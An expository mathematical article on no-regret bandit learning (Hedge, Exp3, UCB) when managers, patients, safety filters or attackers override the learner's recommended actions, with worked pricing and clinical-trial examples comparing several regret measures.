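# No-regret learning when someone else overrides the learner's actions

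## No-regret learning and what an override is

No-regret learning is a branch of the theory of repeated decisions. Its algorithms repeatedly choose an action from a fixed list and observe the reward. Over many rounds, their average reward is nearly as high as the best single action on the list would have given. James Hannan and David Blackwell began the theory in the 1950s as a way to play repeated games, and computer scientists later rediscovered it through machine learning. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes this history and typical uses, including placing advertisements, routing data packets and testing website designs. Sellers on online marketplaces now also use algorithms to set prices, and *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) treats having no regret as a weak form of rationality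 that economists can reasonably assume of such software.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the rewards to harm the algorithm. But the standard model assumes that the action the algorithm chooses is the action that happens. Often an override prevents this, such as when a manager changes the price, a patient skips the pill, or a safety system blocks the command.

### The repeated decision

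Suppose a shop's repricing program picks one of three prices, A, B or C, every morning. We scale the day's profit to lie between 0 and 1. On average, A earns 0.9, B earns 0.5 and C earns 0.1. The program starts without this information.

In general there are $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. In round $t$, each action $a$ has a reward $r_t(a)$ between 0 and 1, which the learner cannot see in advance. The learner chooses an action $a_t$, usually by drawing it at random from probabilities $p_t(a)$ computed from past rounds. It then earns $r_t(a_t)$ and receives some feedback. In the basic model, the learner's choice does not affect later rewards, so today's price has no effect on what tomorrow's prices would earn.

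Under full feedback, the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned. A trader who can look up the closing price of every share, including the ones they didn't trade, has full feedback. The shop normally has only bandit feedback, which means it sees what the executed action earned but not how many customers would have bought at other prices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and the literature often calls actions "arms". A learner with bandit feedback has to try actions that look poor in some rounds, because it has no other way to find out whether they are.

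### External regret and swap regret

External regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

Over 10,000 days, posting A every day would earn the shop about 9,000. A program that picked each of the three prices equally often would earn about 5,000, so its external regret would be about 4,000, or 0.4 a day, and that daily average would never shrink. An algorithm is no-regret if $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the rewards.

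Swap regret sets a harder test. Instead of one fixed action, it allows any rule $f$ that replaces each action by some action, possibly itself, and asks how much the best such rule would have added:

$$S_T = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r_t(f(a_t)) - r_t(a_t) \big).$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the swap rules include those that replace every action with the same one. It can be much larger. Suppose the shop's profits now depend on the day, and half the days are quiet and half are busy. On quiet days the program posts A, and prices A, B and C would earn 0.5, 0 and 0.9. On busy days it posts B, and they would earn 0, 0.5 and 0.1. Over one quiet and one busy day the program earns 1.0. Always posting C would also earn 1.0, and always posting A or B would earn less, so external regret is zero. But replacing A with C on quiet days and keeping B on busy days would have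 earned 1.4. The program's choices already separated the two kinds of day, and it failed to use that difference. Swap regret matters most when several learners interact, because of its connection with equilibrium.

Two cautions apply to both definitions. First, the learner and sometimes the rewards are random, so theorems usually bound an average. Many bound what Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call pseudo-regret, the gap to the action that is best in expectation, which is never larger than the expected regret. Second, the comparison uses the rewards that actually occurred, even when an opponent reacts to the learner. If a rival cuts its prices after seeing A on display, posting A all month would have changed the rewards, so $\sum_t r_t(A)$ is no longer what the shop would have earned by sticking to A. The theorems still bound regret in that case, but its meaning is less clear.

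### Hedge, Exp3 and UCB

The obvious strategy is to pick whichever action has earned most so far. It works well when rewards are steady and fails badly when they are not. With two actions whose rewards alternate out of step, the leader at each moment can be the action about to earn nothing. Hartline proves that the trouble extends to every deterministic algorithm: an opponent who can predict the choice gives it 0 and gives everything else 1, and per-round regret stays at one half or more. So a learner that wants a guarantee against arbitrary rewards has to randomise. (Hartline also notes that the follow-the-leader strategy is related to stateless Q-learning, a method common in economists' studies of pricing algorithms.)

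Hedge does this for full feedback. Every action starts with weight 1. After each round Hedge multiplies the weight of action $a$ by $e^{\eta r_t(a)}$, where $\eta$ is a positive number called the step size or learning rate, and it draws the next action with probability proportional to the weights. After $t-1$ rounds the weight is therefore

$$w_t(a) = \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} r_s(a)\Big),$$

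the form in which *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) presents the algorithm. Other authors work with losses, meaning one minus the reward, and get the same probabilities.

The proof of Hedge's bound is short. Let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights and $G^*$ the total reward of the best action.

1. The sum starts at $W_1 = K$ and ends at no less than the best action's own weight, so $\ln W_{T+1} \geq \eta G^*$.
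2. In each round the sum grows by the factor $\sum_a p_t(a) e^{\eta r_t(a)}$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, puts this factor at no more than $e^{\eta g_t + \eta^2/8}$, where $g_t$ is the learner's expected reward in the round.
3. Multiplying the factors together gives $\ln W_{T+1} \leq \ln K + \eta \sum_t g_t + \eta^2 T/8$.

Put the first and third steps together, divide by $\eta$, and the expected regret is at most

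$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term accounts for starting without knowing which action is best, and a larger step size reduces it. The second accounts for reacting too strongly to individual rounds, and a larger step size increases it. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$ makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln K / 2}$. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) derive the same bound for losses in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* and point out that it matches the known lower bound on worst-case regret. This step size requires knowing $T$ in advance. A learner that doesn't know $T$ can guess a horizon and restart with a doubled guess each time it runs out, which makes the constant in the bound somewhat larger.

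For $K = 3$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the step size is about 0.03 and the bound is about 74, or less than 0.01 units of profit per day. Regret is usually below this worst-case bound. If the shop had full feedback and each price earned exactly its mean every day, Hedge would choose A with probability 0.71 after 100 days and above 0.99 after 500, and its total regret would be about 37.

Achieving low swap regret takes a more complex algorithm. Hartline describes one by Blum and Mansour that runs $K$ copies of an algorithm such as Hedge, one for each action, with copy $a$ responsible for the rounds in which the learner uses $a$. Each copy proposes probabilities for the actions. The learner then finds a distribution $p$ such that drawing a copy from $p$ and letting that copy draw the action also gives distribution $p$ over actions. Each copy receives the round's rewards multiplied by the probability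 of its own action. The swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets, and with well-tuned copies it stays below $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or about 363 in the shop.

Exp3 adapts Hedge to bandit feedback. Hedge's update needs a reward for every action, but the learner sees only the reward for the action taken. Exp3 therefore estimates the rewards by dividing the observed reward by the probability with which the learner chose that action, and assigning zero to all the others. If the program posts B one day in twenty and earns 0.9 on such a day, it enters 18 for B on that day and zero on the other nineteen. The estimate is correct on average because an action with probability $p$ contributes $r/p$ a fraction $p$ of the time. This requires the learner's probability of choosing an action to equal the probability that the action takes effect, and an override makes the two differ.

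Dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates vary widely, which weakens the guarantee. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi run Exp3 on losses with step size $\sqrt{2 \ln K/(TK)}$ and prove a pseudo-regret of at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. In the reward version that Hartline presents, the learner also picks a uniformly random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which keeps every estimate below $K/\varepsilon$.

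UCB, short for upper confidence bound, makes a different bet. It assumes that each action's rewards are independent draws from one distribution that never changes. It keeps an average for each action, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total:

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2 N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has used $a$, and $\alpha$ is a setting, above 2 in the simplest proof. A neglected action has a large bonus and eventually gets another try. A well-tested bad action has a small bonus and drops out of contention. If $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the best mean and the mean of $a$, then once the learner has used $a$ about $2\alpha \ln T/\Delta_a^2$ times, it will pick $a$ again only if one of the averages is badly off, which is improbable. With $\alpha = 3$, the shop's program needs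 some 345 trials of B and 86 of C before it can set them aside.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Assumption about rewards | Bound on regret | Shop, 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | full | none beyond the range 0 to 1 | $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ | 74 |
| Exp3 | bandit | none beyond the range 0 to 1 | $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ | 257 |
| UCB with $\alpha=3$ | bandit | one fixed distribution per action | $\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\left(6\ln T/\Delta_a + 3\right)$ | 213 |

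The last two figures are similar, but the gap between them widens as the shop keeps trading. After a million days the Exp3 bound is about 2,570 and the UCB bound about 317, because the Exp3 bound grows with the square root of time and the UCB bound with the logarithm of time. The UCB bound depends on the algorithm's assumption about rewards. UCB is deterministic except when it breaks ties, so Hartline's argument applies to it, and it has no guarantee when an opponent chooses the rewards.

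### Recommended and executed actions

Now suppose someone can change the program's price before it takes effect. The recommended action is the action the learning algorithm chooses in a round, and the executed action is the one that takes effect. An override is a round in which an outside party or process makes the two differ. The number of overrides in $T$ rounds is $m$.

An override rule $\phi_t$ describes the outsider's behaviour in round $t$ by mapping each action the learner might recommend to the action that would then take effect. If the program recommends $a_t$, the shop posts $\phi_t(a_t)$. A manager who leaves the program alone that day applies the rule that sends every price to itself. A manager who insists on C applies the rule that sends every price to C, and there is no override on days when the program recommends C. If A is the highest price and a marketplace caps prices just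 below it, the rule might send A to B and leave B and C unchanged. The number of overrides then depends on the learner, because a program that stops recommending A is never overridden again. Override rules are the same kind of map as the replacement rules in swap regret, but they change the action that takes effect, whereas the replacements in swap regret are hypothetical and calculated afterwards.

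*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) uses the same split between chosen and actual action for an algorithm that recommends treatments. With two options, treatment and no treatment, there are four possible rules for how the recommendation determines the actual action, which have names in the study of clinical trials. Compliers do as the algorithm recommends, always-takers take the treatment regardless, never-takers refuse it regardless, and defiers do the opposite of what it recommends. With three options there are 27 rules.

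When the executed actions differ from the recommended ones, regret depends on which of the two it is computed from. The feedback also becomes ambiguous. An override is visible if the learner later finds out which action took effect, and hidden otherwise.

### Who overrides

The most familiar overrides come from people. Della Penna and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of patients with chronic illnesses do not take their prescribed medication, and they mention sales teams whose hand-written rules override the algorithm that picks advertisements. Such overrides need not be mistakes. A doctor who departs from a recommendation may have seen something during the examination that the algorithm has no data on, and a patient's reasons for refusing a drug may be related to how well it would have worked.

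Safety filters override a learner's actions by design. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys filters for robots and other systems that learn by trial and error under a hard safety requirement. Some filters check each action after the learner has chosen it. If the action fails the check, they substitute a random safe action, the output of a fixed backup controller, or the safe action closest to the original. The check never passes an unsafe action, but it sometimes rejects a safe one.

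An attacker overrides actions to mislead the learner. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) place an attacker between the learner and the environment. The attacker sees each action the learner chooses and may swap it for another. It tries to steer the learner towards a target action while keeping $m$, the number of rounds with a swap, as small as possible. After a swap, the learner receives the reward for the swapped-in action but credits it to the action it chose.

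An override can happen without anyone intervening. In *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (2024), the learner sends its choices over an unreliable link to a device that acts on them, and when a message is lost, the device repeats the last action it received. In the paper's example, the learner sends 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, the third and fourth messages are lost, and the device plays 1, 3, 3, 3, 2, so there are two overrides. A lost message causes no override if the device is already repeating the action the learner wanted. The learner isn't told which messages were lost, so the overrides are hidden from it. *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* (2025) uses the same model, except that the learner is told immediately whether each message arrived. Since the learner also knows the device's rule for filling gaps, it can work out which action took effect.

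Different fields call an override noncompliance, action manipulation, action replacement or an erasure. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025), which studies several learners playing a game, uses "corrupted" for dynamics in which players depart from the actions their algorithm prescribes.

### Falsified rewards and unavailable actions

"Corruption" is an unfortunate term because it suggests a different problem, in which someone alters the reward the learner receives but leaves the action alone. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) analyses an attacker of this kind.

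Suppose the program recommends A and then observes a profit of 0.1. If a manager posted C instead, the shop did earn 0.1, but from C rather than A. If someone altered the sales log, the shop posted A and earned 0.9, and the recorded profit is false. With bandit feedback and a hidden override, the learner cannot distinguish these cases, so some of the mathematics applies to both. The shop's actual earnings differ, though, and so do the outsider's options. Someone who falsifies rewards can report any value, while someone who replaces actions can only choose among the rewards that real actions produce, and in the shop none of those averages below 0.1. Liu and Lai show that, because of this limit, an attacker who replaces actions in only a logarithmic number of rounds cannot make UCB choose the worst action in all but a logarithmic number of rounds.

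An override also differs from an action that the learner knows is unavailable. If a supplier's contract forbids price A on Mondays and the program has the contract terms, it chooses between B and C on Mondays, and its recommendation takes effect. Theorists call this the sleeping bandit problem. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) studies a version in which an opponent decides which actions are available in each round but has to reveal the list before the learner chooses. Regret against an action then counts only the rounds in which that action was available, so regret against price A excludes Mondays. The paper's algorithms keep this regret to the order of $\sqrt{TA\ln K}$, where $A$ here is the largest number of actions available in any round. The bound depends on the length of the whole run, so it guarantees little for an action that is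 available only a few times.

Safety engineers face the same choice of when to intervene. A filter can replace an unsafe action after the learner has picked it, or it can remove the unsafe actions from the learner's options beforehand, which Krasowski and colleagues call action masking. With masking, the action the learner picks is always the one taken. But the filter must work out the full set of safe actions before every decision, which can take too long in complex situations when time is short. A backup controller is then the only workable option.

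## What the guarantee promises once actions are overridden

External regret has a single definition when a learner's recommendations always take effect. Once someone can override them, it has several, because regret compares two totals and each can then be defined in more than one way. In *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, Kallus (2017) models clinical trials whose patients may refuse their assigned treatment, and describes "various and divergent notions of regret" that all agree only if every patient complies.

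### Four ways to count regret

Let $b_t = \phi_t(a_t)$ be the executed action in round $t$. The regret of the recommendations is what external regret would be if every recommendation had taken effect:

$$R^{\text{rec}}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

An engineer who wants to know whether the algorithm still learns properly would look at this number. It says little about the shop's actual earnings. For those we need the regret of the executed actions:

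$$R^{\text{exe}}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(b_t).$$

This is how far the owner fell short of the best single price, whether the program or the manager was at fault. To judge the program only on the days when it had its way, let $U$ be the set of rounds in which $b_t = a_t$, and compute the regret on untouched rounds:

$$R^{\text{unt}}_T = \max_a \sum_{t \in U} \big( r_t(a) - r_t(a_t) \big).$$

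Finally, the regret against the best fixed recommendation compares the learner with a program that recommends one action every time and is subject to the same override rules:

$$R^{\text{fix}}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\phi_t(a)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(b_t).$$

It measures how much better the program could have done by giving different advice to the same manager.

The table shows the four measures for the shop over 10,000 days. For simplicity, the program recommends the same price every day, and A, B and C earn exactly 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, except on the holidays in the last row.

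| Override rule | Program recommends | Recommendations | Executed actions | Untouched rounds | Best fixed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 500 days the manager posts C, whatever the program recommends | A | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| A marketplace cap turns A into B every day | A | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The manager turns A into C every day, but leaves B and C alone | A | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
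| The same manager | B | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| On 500 holidays A would earn 0 and C would earn 1, and the manager posts C | A | 0 | −500 | 0 | 0 |

Under the marketplace cap, the shop loses 4,000 that no recommendation could recover. When the manager turns A into C, however, a different recommendation can raise the shop's earnings. If the program keeps recommending A, it has no regret on its recommendations, and none on untouched rounds because there aren't any, but the shop earns only 0.1 a day. If the program recommends B instead, the shop earns 0.5 a day, but two of the regret measures get worse. How useful a theorem is to the shop therefore depends on which regret it bounds.

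### Each override costs at most one unit

The regret of the executed actions and the regret of the recommendations use the same benchmark, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$R^{\text{exe}}_T - R^{\text{rec}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r_t(a_t) - r_t(b_t) \big).$$

In a round without an override the term is zero. In a round with one it lies between −1 and 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. There are $m$ such rounds, and therefore

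$$R^{\text{exe}}_T \leq R^{\text{rec}}_T + m.$$

The argument assumes nothing about who overrides, how the rewards arise or what the learner knows.

*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) proves the bound in both directions for learners that play a probability distribution over actions. It measures an override by adding the probability that some actions lose to the probability that others gain, so replacing one action outright counts as 2. Its rewards run from −1 to 1, twice the range used here, so the two bounds agree. The paper also proves a version for swap regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same reasoning allows a difference of up to $2m$ in swap regret, because an override changes both the action the learner used and the action a swap rule would replace it with.

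How large $R^{\text{rec}}_T$ itself is depends on the feedback. Under full feedback, Hedge computes its weights from the past rewards of all the actions, and the executed action appears nowhere in the formula. So if past executed actions do not affect the rewards, Hedge recommends each action with exactly the same probability as it would without overrides. Its usual bound then applies to the recommendations, and the expected regret of the executed actions is at most

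$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}} + m.$$

With three prices, 10,000 days and 500 overrides, the regret bound is 74 + 500 = 574, or less than 0.06 a day. In the shop, an override lowers profit by at most 0.8, which happens when the manager posts C instead of A. Hedge's own regret was about 37 when each price earned its mean profit every day. The 500 overrides add at most 400, so the total is at most about 437.

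A better learning algorithm cannot remove the $m$ term, because the manager can replace the best price with the worst after the algorithm has chosen. Average regret still goes to zero if the share of rounds that are overridden shrinks to zero. But if the manager keeps posting C on one day in twenty, the shop keeps losing about 0.04 a day on average.

This result suits a trading program whose purchases a risk officer sometimes blocks. A shop would need a reliable model of demand to get full feedback. With bandit feedback, hidden overrides can also lead the learner to make bad recommendations, and regret can then grow linearly.

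### Overriders who know better

An override can also gain up to one unit. In the last row of the table, the manager knows about the holidays and the shop beats its best single price by 500. Della Penna and colleagues describe a medical counterpart they call corrective compliance, in which patients who would benefit from a treatment are more likely to take it because they have information about themselves that the algorithm lacks.

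Kallus gives an example with three treatments. Five in eight patients are compliers, who take whatever the doctor recommends. The others take treatment 1 if the doctor recommends 1 or 2, and treatment 2 if the doctor recommends 3. The figures are average outcomes, and higher is better.

| Treatment | Outcome for compliers | Outcome for the others | Average if everyone took it | Average if doctors recommended it to everyone |
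|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −0.875 | −0.875 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.625 | −2.125 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.75 | 0 |

If everyone had to take the same treatment, treatment 2 would be best, with an average of −0.625. But recommending treatment 3 to everyone gives an average of 0, because the patients whom it would harm switch to treatment 2. An algorithm that always recommends 3 therefore has a regret of −0.625 per patient on the executed actions. This measure is an awkward test of learning, because an algorithm can look excellent on it thanks to its patients' good judgement.

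Always recommending 3 also has zero regret against the best fixed recommendation, but the compliers would each have done one unit better on treatment 1. Kallus calls the shortfall on these patients the compliers' regret, and proves that keeping it low can conflict with keeping regret against the best fixed recommendation low. Suppose no treatment that is best for compliers is also a best recommendation for the whole population. If the algorithm recommends a treatment that is best for compliers, it falls short of the best fixed recommendation. If it recommends any other treatment, it falls short whenever the patient is a complier. At least one of the two regrets must therefore grow linearly with the number of patients.

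Which regret matters depends on how people will respond to later recommendations. Kallus argues for the compliers' regret in clinical trials, since many more patients may accept a treatment once a trial has shown that it works. The best fixed recommendation makes more sense as the target for an app whose users will always ignore some of its advice. The two regrets conflict only when the pattern of refusals is fairly complicated. With two treatments and no defiers, they are equal, because the recommendation affects only the compliers.

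The compliers' regret is close but not identical to the regret on untouched rounds, because untouched rounds can include patients who are not compliers. A complier would follow any recommendation, but a patient who insists on treatment 1 also leaves the round untouched when the doctor recommends treatment 1.

A bandit learner can control its regret against the best fixed recommendation without knowing that overrides exist. Let $r'_t(a) = r_t(\phi_t(a))$ be the reward the learner earns by recommending $a$. After recommending $a_t$, the learner observes $r'_t(a_t)$, so it faces an ordinary bandit problem with rewards $r'_t$. Della Penna and colleagues point this out for any bandit algorithm that credits each reward to the action it recommended. In the shop, Exp3's bound of 257 therefore holds for this regret however many overrides there are.

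Surprisingly, more feedback can lead to lower profit. In the example of the manager who turns A into C, Exp3 receives a profit of 0.1 after recommending A and 0.5 after recommending B, so it comes to favour B. Hedge's full feedback shows that posting A would have earned 0.9, so it keeps recommending A and the manager keeps posting C. The extra information is about executed prices, but the program controls only the recommendation. To do well against the best fixed recommendation, Hedge would have to use the rewards $r'_t$, which requires knowing what the manager would have posted after each recommendation.

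### Days without an override

If overrides are rare, regret on the untouched rounds is a roughly fair test of the program. Leaving a round out of the sum changes the regret against any action by at most 1, so $R^{\text{unt}}_T \leq R^{\text{rec}}_T + m$. But if overrides are common, regret on the untouched rounds can be linear even when the recommendations have very little regret.

Suppose there are two actions, and in each round a fair coin decides which one gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. The overrider knows how the coin landed, and steps in only when the learner recommends the action with reward 1, replacing it with the other action.

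No algorithm can predict the coin, so half the recommendations are winners on average, and the overrides fall on exactly those rounds. On each untouched round, the learner gets no reward, while the other action would have given a reward of 1. Over the untouched rounds, the two actions' total rewards therefore add up to $T/2$ in expectation, and the better action accounts for at least half of that. So the expected regret on untouched rounds is at least $T/4$, which is 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

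The recommendations are as good as they could be. Their expected regret is about 40, which comes only from the lead that one action gains by luck. The executed actions have a regret of about 5,040, which equals the bound $R^{\text{rec}}_T + m$ because there are about 5,000 overrides. The regret against the best fixed recommendation is zero, because the losing action is executed whatever the learner recommends.

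The program looks bad on untouched rounds because the overrider has removed all its successes from the record. This can happen without malice. A manager who looks at the morning's orders before deciding whether to step in is also choosing days by what they are likely to earn, so the remaining days are not a fair sample.

If the manager decides from past data alone whether to take over a day, the program should update Hedge's weights only on the days the manager leaves alone. The program's random draw and the rewards on a given day can't influence the manager's decision about that day, so the days left alone form an ordinary Hedge problem with fewer rounds, and the proof of the usual bound applies unchanged. If the manager leaves 9,500 days alone, the regret on those days is at most about 72 with a suitable step size. The program has to find out by the evening whether the manager took over.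 A day must count as taken over even if the manager happens to post the price the program recommended, because otherwise the program's own draw would help decide which days count.

Skipping the overridden days when updating can make a large difference. Suppose the manager overrides the program every second day, and on those days C would earn 1 and the other prices nothing. On the remaining days A earns 0.6, B earns 0 and C earns 0.1. Over all 10,000 days C is the best price, with 5,500 against 3,000 for A, so a program that updates every day soon recommends C almost always. It then earns 0.1 instead of 0.6 on each day it controls, and its regret over those days is nearly 2,500. If it updates only on the days it controls, and sets its step size for 5,000 rounds, its regret over those days stays below 53.

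Theorists have studied more general versions of regret on selected rounds, including the sleeping bandit problem. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) covers its counterpart under full feedback. In *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2010), the rule that selects the rounds may depend on the whole history, and the bound for $K$ comparisons, each with its own selection of rounds, is of order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) handles many overlapping sets of rounds at once, including every unbroken stretch, and the learner doesn't need to know the sets in advance. A shop could use such an algorithm to keep regret low over the whole year and over each quiet month between two takeovers. No algorithm can keep regret low on rounds selected as in the coin example.

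### When customers or rivals react

All four measures use the rewards as they occurred, so they have the same weakness as external regret when customers or rivals react to the executed prices.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the ordinary comparison is odd when others react to the learner's actions. The benchmark is what the learner would have earned if it had secretly played another sequence of actions while everyone else reacted to the original one. An algorithm can even achieve low regret without learning to choose well, by finding an action that makes every action worthless afterwards, which they describe as making its competitors look bad.

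They propose policy regret instead. The reward in round $t$ may now depend on all the executed actions so far, and the benchmark is what a fixed action would have earned if the learner had used it from the start:

$$P_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \ldots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(b_1, \ldots, b_t).$$

If the rewards ignore the past, this is the same as the regret of the executed actions.

In the shop example, suppose C is a sale price, and customers who saw it yesterday wait for the next sale, so A earns only 0.4 on the day after C. The program always recommends A, and the manager posts C on 500 scattered days. The ordinary regret of the executed actions is still 400, because it includes the gap between C and A on the override days but not the drop in A's earnings on the days after. Policy regret compares the shop with one that never held a sale, so it adds 0.5 for each day after an override,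 and the total is 650. That is more than one unit per override, so the bound from the previous pages does not carry over to policy regret. If the last $L$ executed actions affect today's reward, one override can lower the rewards in its own round and in the next $L$ rounds, reducing the total reward by up to $L+1$ when the recommendations are held fixed.

There is no such limit when the opponent has unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that for every learner some opponent causes linear policy regret. The opponent picks an action that the learner is likely to choose first. If the learner starts with that action, every action earns 0 from then on. If it starts with any other, every action earns 1. In the shop, the learner has at least a one-third chance of starting with some particular price, so the expected policy regret is about 3,300 or more over 10,000 days. Ordinary regret after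 the first day is zero, because all prices then earn the same. A manager could cause all of this policy regret by overriding the learner once, on the first morning.

A guarantee is possible again if the memory $L$ is short. The learner keeps each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $L$, and treats the batch as one round whose reward is the average over the batch. If the original algorithm has regret at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

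$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{TL}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the regret of choosing among batches. The second accounts for the first $L$ rounds of each batch, which still show the effects of the previous action, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With the best batch length, the bound for Exp3 grows as $T^{2/3}$. If the shop keeps each price for eight days and customers remember only yesterday's price, the bound over 10,000 days is about 2,600, ten times Exp3's bound for ordinary regret.

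The theorem assumes that the learner's actions take effect, so a mid-batch override can spoil that batch's average as well as costing money. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that $T^{2/3}$ is the attainable rate under bandit feedback when changing actions carries a penalty and losses may drift, so the slower growth is not just a weakness of batching.

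Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret can be incompatible with low external regret, so a learner that passes the policy-regret test may still fail the other. In their example, with one number changed, if the shop posted the same price on the previous two days, repeating it earns 0.6 and changing it earns 1. If the previous two prices differ, the shop earns nothing today at any price. Each change therefore earns 1 on its own day and 0 on the next, an average of 0.5, so the shop does best by never changing its price. But a change would have earned 1 on any of those days, so the constant price has an external regret of 0.4 a day. The program can reduce its external regret only by changing the price often, which lowers its earnings. (In the paper, repeating a price earns 0.5. A shop that changes its price every second day then earns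 as much as one that never does, and has no external regret, so the example needs the higher figure.) The paper also shows that the conflict disappears when both sides use sufficiently stable no-regret algorithms.

External regret is still a meaningful test when nobody reacts to the learner, and *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) gives stationary bandit problems as an example. Policy regret is the better measure for a shop whose customers or rivals remember its prices, as long as there is some reason to believe they forget those prices fairly soon.

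The overrider may also react to the program's earlier recommendations. Regret against the best fixed recommendation is calculated using the manager's actual rule $\phi_t$ for each day. But a manager who steps in more often after a few strange recommendations would have behaved differently towards a program that recommended B every morning. To find out what a fixed recommendation would have earned, we would have to work out how both the manager and the customers would have reacted to it.

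## Hidden overrides when only one outcome is seen

Overrides don't affect Hedge's recommendations under full feedback, but a shop with bandit feedback sees only the profit from the price on display. If the program recommends A and the manager quietly posts C, the program records C's profit as A's. This misattribution can reduce profit far more than the overrides themselves, because each false entry influences later recommendations.

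### How 150 overrides cost the shop 40,000

Suppose the manager posts C whenever the program recommends A, and leaves B and C alone. The program runs the version of UCB that Liu and Lai attack, which picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are, and 1/2 is always large enough for rewards between 0 and 1. This is the earlier UCB formula with $\alpha = 4.5$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every price earns exactly its mean each day for 100,000 days.

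Each trial of A yields 0.1, so A's average stays at 0.1 while B's is 0.5. The program returns to A only when A's uncertainty bonus exceeds B's by 0.4. By the end, B's bonus has shrunk to 0.016, so A's must reach 0.416. Solving $1.5\sqrt{11.5/N_A} = 0.416$ gives about 150 trials of A in the whole run.

| After 100,000 days | No overrides | Manager turns A into C |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations of A, B, C | 99,811, 150, 39 | 150, 99,700, 150 |
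| Total profit | 89,909 | 49,880 |
| Regret of the recommendations | 91 | 40,000 |
| Regret of the executed actions | 91 | 40,120 |
| Regret against the best fixed recommendation | 91 | 120 |

The shop loses 0.8 directly from each of the 150 overrides, or 120 in total. It loses the other 40,000 on days when nobody overrode the program. The bound $R^{\text{exe}}_T \leq R^{\text{rec}}_T + m$ still holds, but it no longer helps, because the regret of the recommendations has grown from 91 to 40,000.

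The damage depends sharply on the number of overrides. If the manager stops after 100, the program stays away from A until about day 8,200. The next trial of A earns 0.9, which raises A's average by more than the extra trial lowers its bonus, so the program stays with A from then on. The shop loses about 3,400. Fifty more overrides would have misled the program for the whole 100,000 days. The number of times UCB tries an action that looks poor grows with the logarithm of time, so the time for which the program is misled grows exponentially with the number of overrides.

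### Good advice for the wrong manager

The last row of the table is small because B is the best recommendation to give this manager. Exp3 would find it too, because its bound for this regret holds under any sequence of override rules. As *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes, the adversarial bandit model makes almost no assumptions about how losses arise, so the rules can change daily and depend on everything that has happened so far. The manager can also look at today's recommendation before acting, because an override rule contains a reply to each possible recommendation. The only restriction is that the manager's list of replies for a given day can't depend on the program's random draw that day.

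UCB can do badly even against the best fixed recommendation. It did well in the example because the profits it recorded under A all came from C, and so had one fixed distribution. But suppose the manager works out each morning which price UCB will recommend, which is possible because UCB is deterministic. The manager's rule for the day then replaces that price with C and leaves the other two unchanged.

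UCB then receives 0.1 whichever price it recommends, so it rotates through the three prices. A program that always recommended A would have avoided the override on two days in three and earned an average of 0.63 a day. Over 10,000 days, UCB's regret against the best fixed recommendation is about 5,300. Hartline's argument about deterministic algorithms also applies here, with overrides replacing hand-picked rewards. For the same reason, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a randomised learner against an adversary that adapts. Exp3's bound of 257 would still hold, because a manager cannot base the day's rule on a price that the program has not yet drawn.

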